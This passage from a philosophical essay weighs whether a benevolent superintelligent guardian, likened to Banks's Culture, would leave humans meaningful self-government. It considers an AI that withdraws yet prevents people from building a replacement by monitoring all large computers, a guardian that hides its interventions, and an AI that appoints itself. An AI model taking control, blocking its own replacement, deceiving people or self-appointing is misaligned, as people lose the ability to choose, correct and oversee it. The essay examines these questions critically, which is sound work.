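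Banks told Strange Horizons that when the Culture interfered in other societies without permission, it had to be able to prove, not just assert, that it was generally doing the right thing, and that the justification always had something to do with statistics. A guardian could meet part of this standard by publishing estimates of how many lives it had saved. Those estimates would not show whether a people would have got rid of their tyrant by themselves five years later, or how much doing so would have meant to them.

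### What is left at stake

A guardian that is always ready to rescue people can make their decisions matter less. Suppose two countries with nuclear weapons are negotiating, and both know that the guardian would stop the missiles. If the talks succeed, the negotiators cannot say they saved the world. They may also bluff more, just as bankers may take more risks when they expect a bailout. But they still decide whether their countries fight a conventional war, which could kill hundreds of thousands of people.

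How much remains at stake depends on when the guardian steps in. A top-up to ten dollars would interfere with people's efforts far less than the top-up to a million, and a guardian that prevents only extinction is like the smaller top-up. It takes away one great achievement, humanity's survival by its own efforts. People still have to deal with wars, elections and famines, and their decisions about these matter enormously, but only because the guardian is willing to let so many of them die.

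It could step in sooner, for example to stop any massacre or famine, and leave people to settle taxes, schools and the boundaries between their countries. That would still be a good deal of self-government. Most politics in peaceful countries is about matters like these, and the people who take part do not usually feel that it is a game.

The guardian could also hide, so that people would negotiate as carefully as if they were alone. But they would then be wrong about their own history and have no say in when the guardian acted.

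### People who would have asked for help

Machines that withdraw for the good of humanity also decide for everyone who wanted them to stay. One of Yudkowsky's readers says he would definitely want new superintelligences around, if only for diversity. A father whose daughter has leukaemia would have a much stronger reason to want them. It is not obvious how machines built to give people the future they want could leave while most people were begging them to stay. Russell might say that what people ask for today can differ from how they want their lives to go, as when a man who wants to give up smoking asks for a cigarette. But the father is not confused about what he wants.

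A surgeon can retire without ruling over anyone, but an AI that withdrew could only keep people from replacing it by ruling over them. People who had once had a superintelligence to help them would soon try to build another. If the first one let them, they might be without help for only a few years. If it stopped them, it would have to watch every large computer on Earth and forbid people to build the most useful machine they could have. Controlling one of the most important decisions people could make, without their agreement, would also be a benevolent takeover, even if the AI left them to decide everything else.

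The AI could avoid some of this by letting communities choose. The minority that opposed the Idiran war left the Culture, and Banks says that people who dislike the Culture can move to another civilization if they give up its technology. On Earth, some towns might live with AI and others without it, while a guardian kept the peace and made sure that anyone could leave. A town without AI would have real decisions to make about its schools and water supply. If a child there fell seriously ill, her parents could take her to a nearby town with AI for treatment. Nobody would have to die to keep the town independent, but residents would need one another less than people did before AI, because they would know that help was nearby.

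Somebody would still have to appoint the guardian. If people chose it in a free vote and could dismiss it, it would not have taken over, and choosing it wisely might be one of their achievements. If an AI appointed itself and did the same job, the towns would have just as much left to do, and the main remaining objection would be that people have a right to decide who has power over them.
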